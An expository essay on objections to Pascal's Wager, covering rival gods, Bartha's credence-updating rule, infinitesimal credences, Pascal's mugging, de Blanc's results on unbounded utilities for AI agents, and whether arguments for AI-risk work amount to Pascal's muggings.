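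Duncan thinks that a perfect being would not exclude people for beliefs they hold innocently. The philosopher Philip Quinn had argued that nobody deserves infinite happiness, so God does no injustice by withholding it from some people. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who gives undeserved Halloween candy to every child except the one with red hair. The teacher owed nobody candy but still acted wrongly.

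This makes both of Duncan's gods very improbable, since both exclude people for their beliefs. He puts the probability of each at a small fraction of 1% at most. The New Testament is some evidence for the Christian-favoring god, though he considers it weak. The skeptic-favoring god has a moral advantage, because it at least rewards people for respecting a lack of evidence. Duncan concludes that nobody can reliably say which god is more likely. He thinks this "modest" objection defeats the Wager as usually stated.

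The modest objection is more persuasive than the ambitious one, but it depends on a disputable reading of the evidence. Because H magnifies even the smallest difference between the two credences, the objection works only if people can't tell which is greater. Christians who find the Gospels more credible than Duncan does will think they can tell. Atheists and agnostics, whom Oppy also has in mind, usually lack that confidence.

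### Bartha's rule

Paul Bartha tries to eliminate the rival gods without first settling which is likelier. The Wager asks people to raise their credence in God because of what they stand to gain. Bartha has them do this repeatedly, using his relative utilities, which are 1 for salvation and 0 for everything else. His rule, as set out in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, is:

new credence in a god = old credence × expected utility of wagering on that god ÷ average expected utility

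The average weights each wager by the current credence in its god. So credence rises in gods whose wagers are better than average and falls in the others.

Take a jealous god, who rewards only its own followers, and a very nice god, who rewards everyone:

| | The jealous god exists | The very nice god exists |
|---|---|---|
| Wager on the jealous god | 1 | 1 |
| Wager on the very nice god | 0 | 1 |

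If the person starts with a credence of ½ in each, wagering on the jealous god is worth 1 and wagering on the very nice god is worth ½. The average is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, and the new credence in the jealous god is ½ × 1 ÷ ¾ = 2/3. Wagering on the very nice god is now worth 1/3, the average is 7/9, and the next credence in the jealous god is 6/7. The credence after that is 42/43, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

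Bartha requires credences to be a stable equilibrium, which means that the rule leaves them unchanged and restores them after any small disturbance. Complete credence in the very nice god fails this test, because even a tiny credence in the jealous god would grow. Bartha also requires strong stability, so if someone adds a new god to the table with a small credence, that credence must shrink toward zero.

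Oppy accepts that the jealous god wins against a balanced collection of the usual rivals, including perverse gods who reward the followers of some other gods but not their own. Bartha conjectures that once defenders have answered the other objections to the Wager, including the worry about changing beliefs for the sake of a reward, rival gods add no further difficulty.

The rule has some strange effects, though. In the example, the very nice god loses nearly all its credence just because it is generous, even though the person has learned nothing new about whether it exists. The rule also doesn't help a person choose between two jealous gods, because it raises the credence of whichever god starts ahead. If the person starts with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the 0.6 rises to 0.69 and then 0.84. A Catholic and a Muslim could therefore both follow the rule and each become more certain of their own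 religion.

### The jealous cartel

Oppy's 2018 answer is the jealous cartel, a group of gods who reward their own and each other's followers, but nobody else, because they accept belief in a god sufficiently like them. In a simplified example, suppose a person has a credence of 1/3 in a lone jealous god and 1/3 in each of two gods in a cartel. Wagering on the lone god is worth 1/3, and wagering on either cartel god is worth 2/3. The average, weighted by credence, is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, so the credence in the lone god falls to 1/3 × 1/3 ÷ 5/9 = 1/5, and then to 1/17 in the next round.

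Oppy's own table adds a very perverse god, who rewards everyone except its followers, and a very nice god. With these gods included, equal starting credences still lead to complete credence in the cartel.

Bartha's stability requirement still excludes the cartel, but for a reason that hardly seems to matter. Suppose a person has divided all their credence equally between the cartel's two gods, and something shifts the division to 51% and 49%. The rule leaves the division there, so the original credences were not stable. But the person would win the reward from either god just as before. Oppy calls such credences "quasi-stable" and sees no reason to prefer full stability. He adds that the more gods the cartel has, the fewer starting credences lead to the lone god.

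A defender can reply that wagering on the lone god is still best if that god has a higher initial credence than the whole cartel. Since the cartel's members reward only believers, the cartel gives people no reason to remain atheists. Oppy doesn't recommend wagering on the cartel either. The best cartel would seem to be an infinitely large one, which would bring back the infinities that relative utilities were meant to remove.

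### A god who rewards refusal

The other god Oppy adds in 2018 is more useful to an atheist. It rewards people for virtue if their motives are good, and gives nothing to those who act on Pascal's calculation.

| | The jealous god exists | The virtuous god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager on the jealous god | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wager on the virtuous god | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtuously refuse to wager | 0 | 1 | 0 |

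Bartha's rule doesn't apply to refusing to wager. The rule adjusts the credence in each god according to the reward for wagering on that god. Refusing to wager is not a bet on any god, so its reward cannot increase any credence.

Bartha might leave this god out of the table. He holds that a god doesn't deserve a positive credence merely because it is logically possible, and that a new god has to be similar to those already under consideration. Oppy finds it odd to admit a very perverse god, whose motives are hard to understand, and exclude one who simply respects rationality and integrity.

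Pasternack objects instead that a sincere wagerer can't choose a god who forbids wagering. Oppy concedes that there may be something paradoxical about considering such a god while deciding whether to wager. Anyone who refused to wager in order to win this god's reward would still be acting on Pascal's calculation, and so wouldn't receive the reward. But people who refuse because they think belief should follow the evidence aren't betting, and would receive the reward if this god existed.

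Without the updating rule, we can still use Bartha's relative utilities to compare wagering with refusing. The expected utility of wagering on the jealous god equals one's credence in that god, and the expected utility of virtuously refusing equals one's credence in the virtuous god. People who think the jealous god is more likely therefore still have a reason to wager, but those who can't tell which god is more likely don't.

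## When the probability is tiny: infinitesimals, Pascal's mugging and AI priorities

Multiplying a credence of one in a million by ∞ still gives ∞. Oppy has argued since 1991 that a person's credence in God might be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, and then the product is no longer simply ∞. Rescher writes as if a probability must be either zero or finite, in which case only a credence of zero, such as a convinced atheist's, could defeat the calculation. Oppy therefore adds cautious sceptics, whose credence is infinitesimal, to Rescher's list of people whom the Wager will not persuade, and argues that Pascal's readers ought to be among them.

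Oppy starts with someone who considers infinitely many possible gods equally likely. Suppose this person gives each god a credence of 0.001. The credences for a thousand gods add up to 1, and one more god brings the total to 1.001, which is impossible if only one of them can exist. Any other positive real number leads to the same problem after enough gods. So the credence for each god, including the Christian God, must be zero or infinitesimal.

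If the credence in God is infinitesimal, the Wager's result depends on the size of the infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a credence of 1/∞, which cancels the reward, so that ∞ × 1/∞ = 1. If a religious life means giving up 10 units of utility, wagering is worth about 1 − 10 = −9, and the person should decline. But the surreal numbers contain many infinities. With a credence of 1/ω, a reward of ω gives a product of 1, while a reward of ω² gives a product of ω, and the person should wager.

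In 1991, Oppy said that the product of an infinitesimal probability and an infinite utility depends on their exact sizes. By 2018 he preferred to leave the product undefined, because if we divide an infinite set into infinitely many equal parts, each part could have one member, or two, or three, or infinitely many. For example, the whole numbers can be divided into infinitely many pairs or infinitely many triples.

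Defenders of the Wager might refuse to allow infinitesimals. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* replies that they are the natural counterpart of infinite utilities. If a reward can be so large that adding to it makes no difference, it is hard to see why a credence can't be so small that subtracting from it makes no difference. Pascal himself seems to have had the idea. Hájek and Jackson quote his remark that even with only one favourable chance out of an infinity, a person should play for "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", which they consider the first reference to infinitesimal probability.

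### The guardian's favourite number

In *Arguing about Gods*, Oppy gives an example that doesn't involve rival religions. A guardian controls the entrance to a source of infinite utility and has a favourite natural number. People get in only if they have a correct belief about which number it is, but they have no information that would help them identify it. Each number is possible, so none should get a credence of zero, and nothing favours one number over another. The only way to give them all the same nonzero credence is to make it infinitesimal.

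Oppy admits that this doesn't show that anyone could reasonably have an infinitesimal credence in God, and he allows that a defender of the Wager could add a premise excluding such credences. The example also gives less reason than it seems to for treating all the numbers as equally likely. Someone guessing a stranger's favourite number would think 7 likelier than a particular forty-digit number, and might think the same about a guardian's.

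Oppy casts more doubt on it in his 2018 chapter, where he discusses some gods invented by Richard Gale. One god rewards all and only those who believe in it and step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another requires two cracks, and so on. Gale compared them to a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, in which each ticket has an infinitesimal chance of winning. Oppy now doubts that such a lottery is coherent, though he concedes that this is controversial. In his arithmetic, no number multiplied by ∞ gives 1, so the tickets can't have equal chances that add up to 1.

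A person also doesn't need infinitesimals to take all of Gale's gods seriously. The one-crack god could get a credence of 1/2, the two-crack god 1/4, and the n-crack god 1/2ⁿ. These credences are all positive and add up to 1. The same method would work for the guardian's number and for most of the gods in the 1991 paper, since they too form countable lists, which can be numbered first, second, third and so on. This doesn't help Pascal, because any positive credence multiplied by ∞ is ∞, so the gods tie. But the credences are very uneven. The one-crack god gets 512 times as much credence as the ten-crack god just because it comes earlier in the list.

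Oppy therefore bases the case for infinitesimals on uncountably many gods, such as one for every real number. If only one of them can exist, at most one can have a credence above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on. Every god with a positive real credence is included at some step, so there are only countably many such gods. The rest, which are most of the uncountable collection, must have a credence that is zero or infinitesimal.

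That is sound mathematics, but it doesn't tell us which gods get the ordinary credences. Someone could give the Christian God a credence of 0.001 and the others infinitesimal ones. Oppy replies that the other gods then make the expected utility of wagering undefined. If a god with an infinitesimal credence ε also rewards Christians, wagering has an expected utility of 0.001 × ∞ + ε × ∞, and the second term is undefined. A defender of the Wager can fairly reply that ε × ∞ isn't negative, whatever its value, so adding it to ∞ should still give ∞. This reply doesn't work if the extra god infinitely punishes Christians, because ε × (−∞) might be −∞.

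Infinitesimals are also a problem for Bartha's relative utilities. Under Oppy's rules, an infinitesimal p satisfies p + p = p, so half of p is no smaller than p, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is again as good as wagering outright. Bartha avoids this by allowing only real-valued credences. Oppy thinks that restriction is unjustified if infinite utilities are acceptable.

### Credence ranges that include zero

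Few people have a precise credence in God, and Oppy suggested in 2006 that a range often describes them better. Someone who suspects that the idea of God is incoherent, but isn't sure, might have a range from 0 to 0.001. Wagering is worth −10 at a credence of 0 and ∞ at every other credence in the range, so the calculation gives no single answer. Hájek had raised this objection in 2000. Pascal's claim that reason can't decide whether God exists seems to invite the objection, and might even support a range from 0 to 1.

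Alexander Pruss (2007), reviewing Oppy's book, objects that no evidence could move such a range off zero. He imagines every computer screen flashing "I am God: listen to my revelation" in colours the screen can't produce. In the same scenario, mathematicians find correct solutions to open problems on gold-edged paper signed "God", similar papers list the exact time of every Geiger counter click over the next 48 hours, and everybody's illnesses vanish. All this could conceivably happen by quantum accident, so its probability without God is not quite zero, but it ought to convince almost anyone.

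Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, shows why it wouldn't convince someone whose range starts at zero. To keep the numbers manageable, suppose that the evidence is certain if God exists and has a probability of one in a million otherwise. The two ends of the range become:

Top: 0.001 × 1 ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.999

Bottom: 0 × 1 ÷ (0 × 1 + 1 × 0.000001) = 0

The new range runs from 0 to 0.999. Pruss counts people as accepting a claim only if their whole range is above 1/2, so this person will never accept that God exists. He concludes that a range including zero is irrational for anyone who lacks a deductive proof of atheism from indisputable premises.

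Susanna Rinard has also argued against such ranges, but only by assuming that God's existence is contingent, meaning that God might or might not have existed. Most philosophers of religion think that God exists necessarily or not at all. Pruss's objection doesn't need Rinard's assumption, and it seems right. A person who suspects that the idea of God is incoherent should be less suspicious after reading the Geiger counter papers.

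Hájek and Jackson mention that the bottom of the range could be infinitesimal instead of zero, but Pruss's reasoning still applies. If the bottom is ε, this evidence raises it to about a million times ε, which is still infinitesimal. Evidence could raise it to an ordinary credence only if that evidence were infinitesimally likely without God. So people who think some conceivable miracle would convince them shouldn't have an infinitesimal credence now. This seems the best reply to Oppy's 1991 argument, and it leaves unbelievers with credences that are very small but not infinitesimal.

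### Large finite rewards

A defender can avoid most of these puzzles by making the reward enormous but finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's audience is finite, so some member has the smallest positive credence in God. If that credence is 10⁻¹² and a religious life means giving up 10 units of utility, any reward above about 10¹³ units makes wagering worthwhile for everyone with a positive credence.

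Oppy grants that giving heaven a finite value removes the infinities and infinitesimals. He finds the value arbitrary, since nothing explains why heaven should be worth N units instead of N + 1, and he wonders whether life in heaven is then supposed to end. He also says a finite value doesn't help against rival gods. But it does favor the likelier god, as in Duncan's calculation, although a very small difference in credence can decide which god that is.

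Suppose a person has a credence of 10⁻⁶ in a god who offers 10¹⁵ units. Leaving out the cost of a religious life, wagering is worth 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁹ units and a coin toss for it half that, so they no longer tie. Now add a rival god with the opposite payoff, who takes 10¹⁵ units from anyone who makes this wager, and give it a credence of 0.9 × 10⁻⁶:

Wager: 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁵ − 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁸

The value has fallen by nine tenths, but wagering is still an excellent bet. If the credence in the rival is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, the total is −10⁸ and wagering is a terrible bet. The decision depends on a difference of two in ten million in the rival's probability, and hardly anyone could defend one estimate over the other. In *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Oppy conjectures that reasonable unbelievers will choose numbers that favour disbelief. They may, but the numbers themselves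 don't give either side an advantage.

A weaker form of Duff's objection also applies when the reward is finite. If going out for a hamburger has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the wager, that chance is worth 10⁻⁹ × 10⁹ = 1 unit, which might be less than the pleasure of the hamburger. With a reward of 10²⁴ units, the chance is worth a billion units, and people would have to choose their lunch by how it affects their chance of conversion. Oppy anticipates this when he says that a finite reward may cripple decision theory as badly as an infinite one if nobody can reasonably ignore it.

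### Pascal's mugging

The same difficulty arises without religion. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a larger number.

Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, a formal method of assigning probabilities. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives shorter programs higher probabilities, with each extra bit roughly halving the probability. A short program can describe a huge number. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. If the third arrow adds ten bits to the program, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number grows by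 a vastly larger factor.

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the idea into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and his credence in the promise is one in 10 quadrillion. Handing over the wallet therefore has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, so he hands it over. The mugger assures him that the reasoning doesn't involve infinite values.

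Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan reply, in a paper that Hájek and Jackson cite, that for every such mugger there is a possible rival who would give Pascal a similar reward for keeping his wallet. This rival resembles Oppy's perverse god. When the reward is infinite, any ordinary credence in the perverse god produces a tie. Here the reward is finite, so the credences have to match almost exactly. If Pascal's credence in the rival is 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, keeping the wallet is worth 90 days from the rival plus one day for the wallet itself, while paying is worth 100 days, so he should still pay. He can refuse only if the rival is at least 99% as likely as the mugger. The mugger has made a promise, which might be very weak evidence that he will keep it, but he might also be testing whether Pascal gives in to threats and bribes. It is hard to believe that a sensible refusal depends on estimating their relative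 likelihood to within 1%.

Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith defends a rule of this kind, but it is hard to say where the threshold should be. Hájek and Jackson describe a case in which, if it snows in Los Angeles next week, a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives. The chance is tiny, but giving the warlord the wallet seems much more reasonable than giving it to the mugger.

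Refusing all such bets also causes problems. Suppose someone will always accept a 1% cut in their chance of a prize if the prize becomes a million times better. Each trade looks attractive, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning is less than one in 500 million. If each trade was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than the first. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that avoiding this conclusion requires either extraordinary aversion to risk at some point or preferences that don't form a consistent ranking.

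### When the sum does not settle

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved a mathematical counterpart to Yudkowsky's worry about fast-growing payoffs. For probabilities of this general kind, a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. De Blanc constructs a series of hypotheses whose payoffs grow like the busy beaver numbers, which record the largest output that programs up to a given size can produce. These payoffs grow faster than the hypotheses' probabilities can shrink.

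Suppose that the nth hypothesis has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and a payoff of 4ⁿ. The expected utility is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + …, which is infinite. If the odd-numbered payoffs are losses instead, the sum is −2 + 4 − 8 + 16 − …, and the running total goes from −2 to 2, −6, 10 and −22 without ever settling. Both failures of Pascal's calculation, the tie and the undefined sum, can therefore occur even when every payoff is finite.

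In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc applies the result to an artificial agent that chooses between policies. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose if its utilities are computable, unbounded and dependent only on what it perceives, and its probabilities resemble Solomonoff's. He suggests that the agent could consider fewer hypotheses or use an uncomputable utility function, but thinks the simplest remedy may be to bound its utilities.

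A bound on utility can also block the mugger's argument. If no outcome is worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, the promise is worth at most 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ of a happy day. The drawback is that even a billion more happy lives would not improve an outcome that has already reached the bound. A very high bound makes this less troubling, but it also lets the mugger promise enough to make up for the tiny probability.

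### The dispute over AI priorities

Some writers apply this reasoning to the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Hájek and Jackson report that Derek Leben drew an explicit analogy with the Wager in 2020, arguing that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh its benefits because it might lead to an infinite loss. Stated this way, the argument has the same problems as other arguments that use infinite utilities. Abandoning AI might also lead to an infinite loss, for instance if humanity then failed to prevent some other catastrophe. Both policies would have an expected utility of −∞, so comparing their expected utilities couldn't show which is better.

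Most arguments for reducing such risks use finite stakes. The future could contain an enormous number of people, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might save more lives in expectation than any ordinary charity. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger who exploits this reasoning. The mugger appeals to research on existential risk (the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential) and to the remote chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's future, rather than claiming magical powers. Balfour discusses existential risk in general, but the same objection applies to anyone who recommends work on AI solely because success would be so valuable that even a minute chance of it justifies the work.

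The usual answer is that the probabilities aren't tiny. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* says people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. Yudkowsky, who coined the term, agrees. He is against paying the mugger, and he has said people working on existential risk shouldn't argue from low probabilities of large impacts. He thinks some interventions have at least a medium chance of working and should take priority over those with a low chance.

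The risk of an AI catastrophe is easy to confuse with the chance that one person's donation prevents it. Suppose that the risk is 5%, and that a billion-dollar research programme would reduce it to 4%. Both numbers are far larger than the mugger's probability. But someone who gives $100 funds only a ten-millionth of the programme, and so reduces the risk by about one in a billion. The Forum's entry compares this to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think that voting is a case of Pascal's mugging.

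The comparison with voting shows that a small share in a large effort isn't suspicious if the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success. But voters know that enough votes will elect their candidate, and nobody knows that enough AI safety research will prevent a catastrophe. Some of it might make one more likely, for example by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner, and this possibility is the equivalent of the rival mugger. If the programme had a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one, the risk would cancel most of the expected benefit.

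Still, the two possibilities wouldn't cancel, and people can investigate them by looking at what earlier research led to, who used it and how quickly. They might find that the 2% should be 0.5% or 4%. Pascal has no comparable way to find out whether his mugger is more likely than the rival. Supporters of AI work are in Pascal's position if their argument depends on a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, but if it depends on a few percentage points, they can argue about the evidence, as people do over vaccines or flood defences.
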